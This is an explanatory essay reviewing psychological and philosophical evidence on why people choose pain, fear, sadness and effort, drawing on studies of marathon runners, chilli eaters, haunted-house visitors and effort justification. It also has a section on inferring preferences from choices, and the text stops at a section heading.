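# Empirical evidence that people value effortful, painful and adverse experiences

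## Pain, suffering, effort, and what a choice can reveal

People and other animals usually avoid pain and hard work, and most theories of motivation in psychology and economics treat both as drawbacks. But people also seek them out. They eat peppers that burn the mouth, climb mountains, and give more to charity when giving hurts. They also report that hardship gave their lives meaning. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have tried to find out why, and especially whether anyone in these cases values the pain, effort or suffering itself, or only something that comes with it.

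Marathon running is a useful case because the pain is nearly universal and runners know about it in advance. In *Pain During a Marathon Run*, O'Connor (2021) reported a 2007 survey of 1,251 recreational runners about their most recent race. All but two had felt pain. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 means "strong", they rated the pain at its main site 5.26 on average, and it began on average around the 25th of the 42 kilometres. Few of them can have been surprised, since the women had run about seven earlier marathons on average and the men about nine. The spread is wide, so a minority of very frequent racers must pull both averages up. But running had also hurt them on more than a fifth of their training days.

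Suppose one of these runners pays the entry fee, hurts for two hours and enters again the next year. Her choice shows that she prefers the whole race to a weekend without it. But the race includes the pain, the crowd, the medal, months of getting fitter and a story to tell afterwards, and paying the entry fee doesn't show how much she values any one of these. Her decision to enter again would look the same whether she hated or relished every kilometre after the 25th.

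### Pain, unpleasantness and suffering

Whether someone values pain depends partly on what the word means. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies tissue damage or resembles one that does. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes the two years of discussion behind that wording. A note to the association's earlier definition, from 1979, states that a pricking feeling that is not unpleasant is not pain.

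That definition may suit a clinic, but here it rules out enjoyable pain, so a person who likes the burn of a chilli could not be in pain. A more useful definition is that pain is a bodily sensation of the kind that injury causes, and is usually but not always unpleasant. Unpleasantness, the felt badness of an experience, is then separate from pain. This distinction is worth making only if the two can vary independently.

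Pain asymbolia is the most striking evidence that people can feel pain without suffering from it. Patients with this rare condition, caused by brain damage, say that a pinprick or a blow hurts but do not seem to mind. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928, and about 30 cases are on record, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. One of their patients laughed, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and held the hand out further towards the examiner. Another patient, whom Stengel saw with Otto Pötzl in the 1930s, said of the pain, "it doesn't bother me". In 1988 Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda pinched, pricked and squeezed six patients with the condition. None complained, and some laughed. The three whose pain thresholds were measured first called a stimulus painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five people without the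 condition. But the range between the point where a stimulus first hurt and the point where it became intolerable was more than 600% greater in the patients.

Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, the source of most of these details, doubt that the patients feel pain. Many of the patients also had aphasia or word deafness, which impair the use or understanding of language, so their saying "it hurts" is weak evidence about what they felt. In one of the 1928 reports, the patient was answering a leading question ("Did that hurt?"), and she went on to say that she did not know what the feeling was and that perhaps her heart hurt. In a 1948 study, two patients repeatedly denied that a pin hurt, even when it drew blood. Other philosophers accept that the patients feel pain but disagree about what they have lost. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they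 have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. If so, the condition is a fault in how they relate to their pain, and we can learn little from it about pain itself. The anatomy is also unsettled. Berthier and his co-workers linked the condition to damage in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, but no study had replicated that link when *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* was published.

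Thirty patients, many with impaired language, are weak evidence for the distinction, but there is also evidence from healthy people. *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997) describes an experiment in which hypnotic suggestions changed how unpleasant volunteers found a painful stimulus while its perceived intensity stayed the same. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, changed with the unpleasantness, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers bodily sensation, did not. Hypnotized volunteers may want to please the experimenter, but that alone seems unlikely to produce this pattern of brain activity.

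Meditators show a similar gap between ratings of pain's intensity and its unpleasantness. In a 2013 study that *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* summarises, Lutz and colleagues applied heat of up to 49°C to the left wrists of 14 long-term practitioners and 14 novices. The two groups rated the heat as similarly intense, but the practitioners rated it as less unpleasant. This does not prove that meditation made the difference, because people who meditate for years may have been unusual to begin with.

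Outward behaviour is a poor guide to pain or suffering. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) describes patients who underwent lobotomy as a last resort against chronic pain. They reported that the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. They still flinched from painful stimuli, often more than other people do, so an observer who saw only the flinching would have concluded that they were in distress.

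Suffering is harder to define. *Defining suffering in pain* (Noe-Steinmüller, Scherbakov and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 111 articles and found no agreement on what pain-related suffering includes. Its own synthesis describes a severely negative response to a perceived threat to one's integrity as a self, which would probably exclude a bad toothache. A plainer definition is enough here. Suffering is an experience that is unpleasant overall and that the person wants to end. A runner with burning thighs may be enjoying herself overall, in which case she is in pain but not suffering. If by kilometre 35 the experience is unpleasant overall and she badly wants the feeling to end, she is suffering, even if she doesn't want to stop running and chooses to go on.

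### Effort and difficulty

Effort is something a person does, whereas pain mostly happens to them. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, define effort as the intensification of mental or physical activity in the service of a goal. Difficulty, by contrast, is a property of the task. Holding seven items in memory is harder than holding three, regardless of who tries or how hard. People generally try harder as a task gets harder, but not when the reward is too small or the task is beyond them. A student who gives up on an impossible exam question, for example, has made very little effort on a very difficult task. Making a task harder in an experiment therefore does not necessarily make participants try harder.

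Effort seems distinct from pain, though it usually feels somewhat unpleasant. In O'Connor's marathon survey, the correlation between how hard runners felt they had worked and how much it hurt was only 0.11, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. People can also be in pain with little effort, as when a dental patient sits still, or work to exhaustion without pain, as a chess player can.

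### Three kinds of utility

Economists use the word "utility" for the value of an outcome to a person, and they commonly infer it from choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that this conflates several things. Experienced utility, in the sense most relevant here, is how good or bad an episode feels while it lasts. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been. Decision utility is how much weight the person gives an outcome when choosing.

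Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps in pain and snatches back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is as likely to use that toaster as the other. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. Anyone who studied only his choices would wrongly conclude that he does not mind electric shocks.

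People with ordinary memories can make a milder version of the mistake. Kahneman and colleagues review the evidence for the peak–end rule, that people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. A marathon ends at a finish line, where a crowd cheers and the runner can stop. Her experienced utility may be low for much of the last 17 kilometres, but by the evening her remembered utility may be high, and her decision utility may be high enough for her to enter again.

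She has not necessarily made an error. Kahneman and colleagues limited their hedonic standard to cases where "a separate value judgment" makes felt experience the relevant test, and a runner may care about things other than feelings. Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake. Money is the usual example of instrumental value, and happiness is the usual example of intrinsic value. The claim that people value suffering intrinsically is much stronger than the claim that they put up with it or find it useful.

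### Six explanations of a painful choice

At least six different things could be going on when the runner signs up again.

1. The pain is a means to something. She wants to be fit, or to raise money, and the way there hurts. In one version the pain is a plain cost that she would gladly shed. In another it does some work: Inzlicht and colleagues point out that effort is visible to others and hard to fake, so it can show commitment, and visible pain may do the same. A painless marathon would then impress nobody, and she might want the pain while caring only about the impression.

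2. The sensation has become enjoyable. People learn to like coffee and chilli peppers, which most of them dislike at first, and a runner may come to like the burn in her legs. She is then in pain and is not suffering.

3. Relief or contrast follows. The good part comes when the pain stops, or it consists in how the bath and the meal seem by comparison with the last hour on the road. Researchers have proposed contrast of this kind to explain why rats, pigeons and even locusts place more value on food that followed hard work.

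4. The pain is part of a whole that she values. Mountaineers prize a climb because it is arduous, and a cable car to the same summit would not give them the same thing more cheaply. The runner may dislike each painful minute and still think that a marathon without them would be a lesser achievement.

5. Memory or self-justification misleads her. She remembers the finish and not the two hours before it, or she has talked herself into thinking that something so costly must have been worth it. With an accurate record of the day in front of her, she might have stayed at home.

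6. She values suffering for itself. She wants the experience to be bad, and would want it even if nothing else came of it. Philosophers dispute whether this is so much as possible.

More than one of these may hold for the same person, and one more choice won't show which ones do. Suppose the runner is offered a free, harmless pill that removes the pain without changing her pace, time or medal. If the pain is only a drawback to her, she will take it. If she enjoys the burn, she will refuse it, but she may also refuse it because she is looking forward to the relief, thinks the pain is part of the achievement, remembers last year's race as better than it was, or wants to suffer.

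Telling these explanations apart takes evidence other than the choice itself. Ratings of unpleasantness during the race would show whether the runner enjoys it, and comparing them with ratings made a week later would show whether she remembers it as less unpleasant than it was. If she wants the relief, a quite different discomfort that ended at the same moment should satisfy her nearly as well. A taste for suffering itself is the hardest to establish, because the experimenter would have to remove the race, the audience, the relief and the story, and find that she still wanted the suffering.

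### Learning what people value from what they do

Preference learning means estimating what people value from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. A social network does this when it uses the posts a person has opened to decide what to show next. In one common approach, a program takes a record of someone's choices and infers the values that would make those choices likely. The result is usually a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. To infer these values, the program needs a choice model, an assumption about how values lead to behaviour. The usual assumption is that people pick what they value most, apart from occasional random mistakes.

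*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) points out that human mistakes are often not random. A program that allows only for random mistakes will infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit values smoking. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated person eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A program with the usual choice model infers that the person prefers doughnuts. A program that allows for the temptation of a nearby treat assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person really preferring the café. That is close to even odds, which seems appropriate given only three meals.

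The marathon runner poses the same kind of problem, and each of the six explanations implies a different way to represent pain in her reward function. If she puts up with pain to get a medal, pain should have a negative number and the medal a larger positive one. If she has come to enjoy the burn, that sensation should have a positive number, at least while she is running. If she values relief or the achievement as a whole, no single number for pain will be right, because its value to her depends on the context. If her memory has misled her, the choice model should account for the error, and the number for pain should stay low. Only a taste for suffering itself would justify a positive number wherever suffering occurs, and a program that inferred such a taste from her race entries would predict that she would refuse an anaesthetic at the dentist.

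## Enjoying burning food, fear and sadness

Chilli burns the mouth without harming it, and most people dislike it at first. Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know how it had become a major flavouring in West Africa and much of Asia, so he lived for a month in a village near Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, where almost every savoury dish contained it. In *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), an interview for the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, he recalled that the village children began to like chilli at about four or five.

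In a hedonic reversal like this one, a person comes to enjoy an experience that was at first aversive, as when a runner comes to like the burn in her legs. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, drew on interviews and measurements in Mexico and the United States, and reported that people who like chilli still feel the irritation. They enjoy the same painful burning that puts other people off, so the children's mouths had not simply gone numb.

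### From false alarm to pleasure

Rozin calls his explanation benign masochism. Suppose someone eats a very hot curry. The chilli sets off an inborn warning system, and her body defends itself with tears and sweat. But she has eaten this curry many times and knows it is harmless, and she enjoys the mismatch between her body's reaction and what she knows. Rozin describes the pleasure as "mind over body" and compares it to mastery.

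Roller coasters fit the same pattern, since the rider's heart pounds although she knows she is strapped in. Sad films fit it more loosely, because the viewer knows nobody has died, but it is less obvious what threat her tears defend against.

The explanation depends mostly on her knowing that she is safe, which the psychologist Michael Apter called a "protective frame". Someone who felt the same burn without knowing the cause would probably be frightened. If Rozin is right, people who like chilli should enjoy their watering eyes as well as the taste, and should want the burn to be strong, perhaps nearly as strong as they can bear. Most animals should also never come to like the burn, because they presumably can't recognise that it is harmless.

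### What people say they like

Rozin, Guillot and colleagues (2013), in *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism*, looked for reversals across a much wider range of experiences. They surveyed 243 students at the University of Pennsylvania and 147 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone rated how much they liked each of 30 things, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as I like anything"). The researchers dropped tobacco because many people were unfamiliar with it. They had expected 26 of the remaining 29 things to fall into eight groups, and a statistical test of which ratings rose and fell together supported the grouping. The table shows the average rating for each group across both samples, and the percentage of people in each sample whose average rating for the group was above 50.

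| Group | What people rated | Average | Students above 50 | Online above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exertion | Being physically active; being exhausted after long effort | 57.0 | 72% | 52% |
| Fear | Thrill rides; frightening films; a pounding heart | 44.7 | 49% | 32% |
| Sadness | Sad music, films, novels and paintings; crying at films or novels | 44.3 | 50% | 33% |
| Burn | Spicy food; tacos with hot sauce; the burn itself; sweating; watering eyes | 38.1 | 34% | 35% |
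| Alcohol | Beer; scotch | 33.6 | 37% | 27% |
| Disgust | Disgusting jokes and exhibits; pinching pimples; picking one's nose | 30.7 | 26% | 14% |
| Pain | Painful massage; the first seconds of a too-cold shower or a too-hot bath | 29.8 | 29% | 11% |
| Bitterness | Bitter foods; unsweetened coffee | 25.4 | 22% | 16% |

The best-liked item was being physically active (60.4), followed by thrill rides (56.5) and spicy food (55.0). The least liked were the flash of cold on entering a shower or the sea (16.8) and stinky cheese (20.2). Being physically active may not be a reversal, since small children run about for fun without being taught to like it.

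Ratings also clustered at both ends of the scale, above 70 and below 30, which the averages don't show. In the online sample, for example, 29% of people rated the burn of spicy food zero and 42% rated it above 50, so few gave a rating near the average of 35.

Ratings varied with the part of the experience being rated. About 65% of the students rated spicy food above 50, but only 43% rated the burn in their mouths that highly. Many people who enjoy the food therefore seem not to like the burn much, and may tolerate it for the flavour. Only 28% rated watering eyes above 50, and 24% sweating. Rozin and colleagues treat enjoyment of these defensive reactions as evidence for benign masochism, but only about a quarter of people reported it for chilli. The evidence is stronger for fear and sadness. Half the students rated a pounding heart above 50, and 55% rated crying at a sad film or novel above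 50.

Within the pain group, students rated painful massage 54 on average, the hot bath 32 and the cold shower 19. Massage is also the one people most often seek out for a benefit, such as looser muscles, so its high rating is weak evidence that the students like the pain.

People who liked one group of experiences tended to like the others somewhat more. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between sadness and alcohol, to 0.47, between disgust and pain. These correlations are too low for a single taste for unpleasant things to explain most of the ratings. Women in the student sample liked sadness much more than men did (56 versus 40). Men in both samples liked the alcoholic drinks more than women did.

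### Just below too much

Rozin first got the idea from an experiment with crackers. He and Schiller gave chilli likers in Mexico and the United States increasingly hot crackers and asked how much they liked each one. Many people's favourite was just below the strength they found unpleasant or refused to try. This is odd, because liking for most things doesn't drop straight from its peak to dislike.

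In the 2013 survey, Rozin and colleagues asked about half of the online sample to rate their agreement with statements such as "My favorite roller coaster is the scariest I can put up with" from 0 to 10, and counted 6 or above as agreement. For roller coasters, 59% agreed, compared with 82% of people who had rated thrill rides above 50. The two figures were 43% and 67% for the burn of chilli, and 37% and 56% for sad music. Agreement was lowest for painful massage, at 24% of everyone and 29% of those who liked it.

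These numbers are not very reliable because only 48 to 58 people answered each question. Every statement was also worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have inflated the results. Still, the low figure for massage is striking because massage was the only one of the seven activities that involved bodily pain outside the mouth.

The cracker results also have a simpler explanation. Suppose someone enjoys the flavour or excitement of chilli, gets more of it as the dose rises, and dislikes unpleasantness as much as anyone. She would also choose the strongest cracker she can stand, even if she took no pleasure in outwitting her body. Under either explanation, the burn was not yet unpleasant at people's favourite strength, so they wanted pain only up to the point where they would have begun to suffer.

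### Rival explanations

Rozin and Schiller found that people who like chilli still feel the irritation, which counts against the idea that people who eat it often just stop feeling it. Rozin and colleagues also cite a 1981 study in which liking grew without a loss of sensitivity. They report, from unpublished work, that people who like sad music hear it as just as slow and soft as people who dislike it do.

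Another possibility is that people enjoy emotional arousal, whatever its source. This explains the enjoyment of fear fairly well. Among the students, liking for frightening things correlated at 0.40 with scores on a standard questionnaire on sensation seeking, the appetite for new and intense experiences. For sadness the correlation was 0.04. Sadness and disgust tend to lower arousal, so excitement can't fully explain why people enjoy negative experiences, though it may explain most of the enjoyment of a roller coaster.

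Opponent-process theory holds that a strong feeling sets off an opposite one, which lingers after the first has faded. On this account, chilli eaters enjoy a pleasant feeling that follows the burn. Rozin and colleagues object that people enjoy the burn while it lasts, as they do a sad song. This seems right, but curry burns in waves, so the pleasure could still follow each wave, and people asked whether they like the burn may well be rating the whole meal.

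Other researchers emphasise that people can have good and bad feelings at once. According to Rozin and colleagues, Andrade and Cohen documented this for fear in 2007. Rozin's group accepts this and regards such mixed feelings as part of benign masochism, but objects that it doesn't explain why the good feelings outweigh the bad. They think the reason is the person's distance from the threat, and they cite work in which people who watched a sad film as observers were more likely to enjoy it than people who immersed themselves in it.

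Rozin and Schiller also allowed for a simpler explanation, which the later survey does little to rule out. Chilli improves bland food, it may have pleasant effects after the meal, and children eat it with people they love. Any of these could make the burn pleasant by association, without any thought of danger.

The dogs and pigs in the Mexican village ate chilli every day in leftovers, but none came to prefer it, as they should have if the rewards of a meal were enough. But they didn't eat in the company of an approving family, so social rewards could still explain why they differed from people. A post by Improbable Research (2010) reports that Rozin and the chimpanzee specialist Keith Kennel had a caretaker offer two captive chimpanzees increasingly spicy crackers. Both gradually came to prefer them to plain ones, and the preference lasted for months and carried over to a different spicy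 cracker. The sample is small, and chimpanzees may well be clever enough to learn that a burning mouth is harmless. But their liking grew while a familiar person was feeding them, as it does in children, which fits the social explanation at least as well as Rozin's.

### Relief, and pain that beats the alternative

Sometimes the pleasure comes from pain stopping. *Pleasant Pain Relief and Inhibitory Conditioned Pain Modulation* gives the example of walking for 20 minutes through a snowstorm at −30°C and then stepping into a warm house. The warmth feels much better than it would have after an evening indoors, even if the person didn't like the cold at all.

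Pain may even feel like relief. Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of context*, applied four-second bursts of heat to the left arms of 16 healthy volunteers. They set three temperatures for each person: a harmless warmth (39.4°C on average), a moderately painful heat (48.9°C) and an intensely painful one (53.3°C). In one session, a green screen warned of warmth. Half the time warmth followed, and the other half an upward arrow replaced the warning and the volunteer felt the moderate heat. In the other session, a red screen warned of intense heat, and half the time a downward arrow replaced it and the same moderate heat followed. The moderate heat was therefore the worst outcome in the first session and the best in the second.

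Volunteers rated the sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). The moderate heat averaged −1.2 when the alternative was warmth and +1.1 when the alternative was intense pain. In the second case, volunteers also sweated less, as measured by skin conductance. Activity fell in parts of the brain that respond to pain and rose in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that responds to rewards.

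However, part of the change was that the moderate heat hurt less in the second session. The volunteers rated its intensity after each session, and the average fell from 5.3 to 3.4. They also rated pain and pleasure on a single scale, so they couldn't report feeling both, and someone glad to have escaped the worst might have moved the slider toward pleasure even though her arm hurt. They rated their feelings about the outcome on a separate scale, but those ratings rose together with the pain-pleasure ratings, with a correlation of 0.70.

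Few people would choose the second session. Volunteers dreaded its warning screen about twice as much as the first session's (5.7 against 2.7), and half of its bursts were intensely painful. The +1.1 alone might mislead a reader into thinking that the volunteers liked being burnt.

Relief is probably part of the appeal of frightening films, too. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror, describes an early experiment with programmes that varied in suspense and in whether the ending resolved it. Viewers preferred suspenseful programmes whose endings resolved the suspense. They also appreciated suspenseful programmes that left it unresolved, though the effect was smaller, so relief can't have been the only appeal.

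### Fear in haunted houses

Haunted houses let researchers study much stronger fear than a film clip produces in a laboratory. Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues (2020), in *Playing With Fear*, fitted heart-rate monitors to 110 visitors, aged 12 to 57, at a haunted attraction in Denmark. Afterwards the visitors rated their fear and enjoyment at three moments when an actor had jumped out at them. Enjoyment rose with fear up to a point and then fell. It peaked at a fear rating of about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, according to Warren (2020), in *Not too scary, not too tame*. Enjoyment was also highest among visitors whose heart rate varied moderately from one few-second stretch to the next, while larger and slower swings were associated with more fear.

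People may still like the most fear they can stand, even though enjoyment peaked at 6, well short of 9. People have different limits, so if each person's enjoyment rose up to their limit and then dropped sharply, the average would still rise and fall gradually. The visitors also weren't assigned a level of fear. Those who were enjoying themselves may have let themselves get more scared, and the anxious may have had a bad time from the first room.

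An earlier experiment by the same researchers did try to change how frightened people were. The Psychologist reports that some visitors tried to maximise their fear and others tried to minimise it. The first group felt far more fear, yet both groups were equally satisfied with the visit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one level of fear is best for everyone. Perhaps the second group enjoyed controlling their fear, which would also be a kind of mastery.

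People can buy a ticket without liking being frightened. FitzGibbon, Morriss and colleagues (2025), in *Affective forecasting during a horror attraction*, questioned 1,029 visitors to the same haunted house, and 441 of them had come mostly because friends, family or acquaintances wanted to. Visitors who find uncertainty hard to bear felt more anxiety and less pleasure than the rest. On the whole, though, visitors had expected more anxiety and less pleasure than they later reported, according to Aarhus University's *Emotional Forecasting in an Immersive Horror Experience*. Some people who stay away might therefore enjoy it, although those who refused to come may have had better reasons for staying away.

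In *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation*, Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024) showed ten short horror clips to 558 people, recruited largely through online film groups. Enjoyment was higher among people who found the clips more frightening and more realistic, and among those with more morbid curiosity, an interest in unpleasant subjects such as death. Disgust lowered enjoyment. Sensation seeking made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other traits, although it had correlated with liking for fear among Rozin's students. The result for realism seems to conflict with the idea that distance from the threat makes fear enjoyable, but the clips may not have tested that idea, because viewers at home know they are safe however realistic a clip is.

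People seem to start enjoying fear early in life, and more people seem to enjoy fear than pain. Petrova (2025), in *The psychology of scary fun*, describes a survey of parents of 1,600 Danish children aged 1 to 17. According to the parents, 93% of the children enjoyed at least one of 19 kinds of scary activity. Speed and heights were the most popular, while rule-breaking activities, including ones that inflict mild pain, were among the least popular.

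### Sad music without the sadness

Most people who love a sad song also say it moves them, so perhaps they enjoy being moved and the sadness is incidental. Vuoskoski and Eerola (2017), in *The Pleasure Evoked by Sad Music*, played five sad excerpts to 308 people. Those who felt sadder liked the music slightly more, with a correlation of 0.22. But sadness was not independently associated with liking once the analysis accounted for how moved people felt.

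Schubert (2024), in *Liking music with and without sadness*, doubts that this settles the question, because such studies use music chosen by the researchers, which may make few listeners very sad. He asked 50 people, mostly music students, to pick a piece that they loved and that made them sad, and then to imagine that the sadness alone could be removed. On average, they thought they would like the piece less, giving a rating of −0.83 on a scale from −2 ("a lot less") to +2 ("a lot more"). When asked directly, 83% said that the sadness added to their enjoyment, and 96% said the same about being moved.

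Schubert concludes that people enjoy the sadness itself, but his experiment only weakly supports this. His listeners had rated their chosen pieces at 90 out of 100, so their liking had much more room to fall than to rise. In a comparison group, 53 people chose pieces that moved them and imagined losing the feeling of being moved. Their liking fell by 0.77, almost the same amount. Perhaps people expect to like a favourite piece less if it loses anything. It is also hard to know what it would be like to hear the *Moonlight Sonata*, one of the chosen pieces, with the sadness gone and every other feeling intact.

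Schubert thinks that emotions have several parts and that one of them changes in art. Sadness normally makes people want to withdraw from its cause, but sad music draws them in. Even if he is right, the listeners weren't suffering, because someone who plays the same sad song three times in a row does not want the feeling to end.

### What nobody seems to like

All this evidence comes from experiences that are safe and mostly easy to stop. A diner can stop eating, and a roller coaster ride lasts only a couple of minutes. Rozin and colleagues deliberately left out sadomasochism and dangerous activities such as climbing cliffs. Parachutists, who risk real harm, may need a different explanation. The evidence is also mostly self-report. A student who rates spicy food at 80 is summing up years of meals from memory, and her rating may be a poor guide to how any one mouthful felt. In the study by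 Leknes and colleagues, by contrast, volunteers rated each burst of heat within seconds.

Some unpleasant sensations never seem to become enjoyable. Rozin and colleagues know of nobody who enjoys nausea and have met nobody who claims to enjoy boredom. They suspect that nobody enjoys pain from the internal organs either. They suggest that nausea and organ pain are such strong signs of illness that people can't be sure they are safe, and so can't enjoy the false alarm. That may be true of a sudden pain in the gut, but it explains seasickness less well, because passengers know it is harmless and some have had it dozens of times. If knowing that the alarm is false were enough to make it enjoyable, some of them should have come to like it by now.

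## How effort adds value and when people avoid it

In Rozin's survey, people liked exertion more than any other group of experiences. But when two tasks earn the same reward, people usually choose the easier one, and rats learn to avoid the more tiring arm of a maze. Psychologists call this the law of least work. People avoid effort, yet they often value things more for having worked for them, and some seem to like the work. Inzlicht and colleagues call this the effort paradox.

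### Effort as a cost

People will also accept a smaller reward to avoid effort, which psychologists call effort discounting. Someone who takes $4 for an easy task over $5 for a hard one is behaving as if avoiding the extra effort were worth at least a dollar to her.

People also tend to avoid mental effort. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau) describes experiments with a memory task in which participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the one a set number of places back. People report more effort as that number rises, and they usually choose an easier version if they can. Some will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions.

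Effort also tends to feel bad while it lasts. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, people doing demanding tasks report anxiety, stress, fatigue and frustration, and the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown contracts. Their blood pressure rises and they sweat more, but this also happens during enjoyable excitement, such as a roller coaster ride. The frown is somewhat better evidence that they dislike the task, although people may also frown just from concentrating.

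One explanation for the unpleasantness is opportunity cost. The mind can do only a few demanding things at once, so someone who concentrates on the letters must give up something else, such as daydreaming. Otto and colleagues point out that daydreaming is presumably just as pleasant whether the task is to remember two letters back or three, so giving it up should be equally unpleasant, yet the harder version feels more effortful. The explanation therefore works only if the easier version leaves some room for daydreaming. If the explanation is right, effort should feel less unpleasant to someone who has nothing better to do.

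### Valuing the result and valuing the work

Effort could add value in two ways. It might make the result worth more, or the work might be worth something to the person whatever comes of it. Inzlicht and colleagues express the difference in formulas. They begin with the total value, to a particular person in a particular situation, of exerting a given amount of effort:

Expected value = Σ (probability of an outcome × value of that outcome) + value of the effort

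The Σ means that she adds up everything that might happen. If effort makes results more valuable, each outcome gets a bonus that grows with the effort:

Value of an outcome = basic value + (w × effort × basic value)

Here w is a number for how much effort affects that person's appreciation of results. If the effort has value itself, the change comes in the last term of the first formula:

Value of the effort = reward from the effort − cost of the effort

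Suppose a climber is choosing a route at an indoor wall. Getting to the top is worth 10 to her, and failing is worth 0. The easy route takes 2 units of effort, and she has a 90% chance of finishing it. The hard route takes 6 units, and her chance is 60%. A third route also takes 6 units, but a hold near the top is missing, so she knows she can't finish. Each unit of effort subtracts 0.5 from what a route is worth to her. The table shows each route's worth if effort only subtracts value, if it also adds a bonus to the result (with w at 0.5), and if instead each unit of effort brings a reward of 2.

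| What effort does for her | Easy route | Hard route | Route she can't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only costs her something | 8 | 3 | −3 |
| Also makes the top worth more | 17 | 21 | −3 |
| Also has a reward of its own | 12 | 15 | 9 |

If effort is only a cost, she takes the easy route. If it adds either kind of value, she takes the hard one. Only the route with the missing hold shows which kind it adds, because she has a reason to start climbing it if she values the effort itself, but not if effort just makes her value the result more. The bonus can also make failure worse. If failing were worth −2 to her, it would be worth −8 after 6 units of effort, which fits the common experience that losing hurts more after trying hard.

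Inzlicht and colleagues conclude that there is more evidence for added value in results than in effort itself.

### An embarrassing way into a dull group

Members of clubs with harsh initiations may like their clubs more merely because only keen people put up with the initiation. *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) described an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning the severity of each woman's initiation. Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women for a series of discussions about the psychology of sex. The experimenter told each woman that she was replacing someone in a group that had already met for several weeks.

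A third of the women joined at once. The rest first had to take an "embarrassment test", supposedly to check that they could talk freely. Half of them read aloud five words such as "virgin" and "petting" to the experimenter. The other half read out twelve obscene words and two vivid descriptions of sex from novels. Everyone who took the test passed. Only one woman refused to take it, so the severe test can't have screened out many of the less keen women.

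Each woman then put on headphones and listened to what she thought was her new group. She actually heard a recording of three students talking haltingly about the sexual behaviour of lower animals, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. She rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales from 0 to 15, for a possible total of 255. The average was 166.7 without a test, 171.1 after the mild test and 195.3 after the severe one. (The control group's two published subtotals add up to 170.1, so one of its figures must be wrong, but the severe group's average is well above the others either way.) The women who had taken the severe test were more generous about the discussion than about the people.

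This experiment is the classic demonstration of effort justification, in which people think more highly of an outcome because they worked or suffered for it. The name is slightly misleading, since reading aloud takes little effort and the unpleasant part was the embarrassment. The mild test made hardly any difference, which suggests that a little unpleasantness isn't enough to produce the effect. Any increase in value was in how the women rated the group, and nothing in the ratings suggests that they liked being embarrassed.

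It is less clear that the suffering caused the increase. The explicit passages may have excited the women or made them hope for livelier meetings, or the women may have been proud of passing a harder test. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, a 1966 replication by Gerard and Mathewson, used electric shocks for the initiation, along with other changes meant to rule out alternative explanations. Unlike an explicit passage, a shock gives people no reason to expect a livelier discussion. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original experiment with 70 people and paid about half of them a reward just for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people got the reward.

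### Why suffering might raise the value of what follows

Aronson and Mills explained their result by cognitive dissonance, a theory that Leon Festinger had published two years earlier. According to the theory, conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable, and people change one of them to relieve the discomfort. A woman who has just read obscenities to a stranger can't easily dismiss the embarrassment. If she also thinks the group is a waste of time, then she has humiliated herself for no reason, so it is easier to decide that the discussion was quite interesting.

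Self-perception theory explains the result without assuming that the woman feels any discomfort. People often work out what they like by observing what they do, much as they work out what someone else likes. The woman notices what she was willing to go through to get in and infers that she must want to belong.

Contrast is a simpler explanation than either of these. A warm house feels so good after a snowstorm because of the contrast. In the same way, even a dull talk about animals is a relief once the woman has stopped reading aloud and is alone with her headphones.

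People may also assume that things that are hard to get are better, because they often are. *Justification of Effort by Humans and Pigeons* (Zentall, 2010) gives the example of a student who is prouder of an A in organic chemistry than of one in golf. She worked harder for the chemistry grade, but it will also help her more when she applies to medical school. Similarly, someone who passes a demanding test to join a group might reasonably expect the group to be good. Aronson and Mills told the women that the existing members had joined before the test was introduced, which weakens that inference. They did this mainly so that the women wouldn't feel closer to the members for having shared their ordeal.

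### The failed test of dissonance

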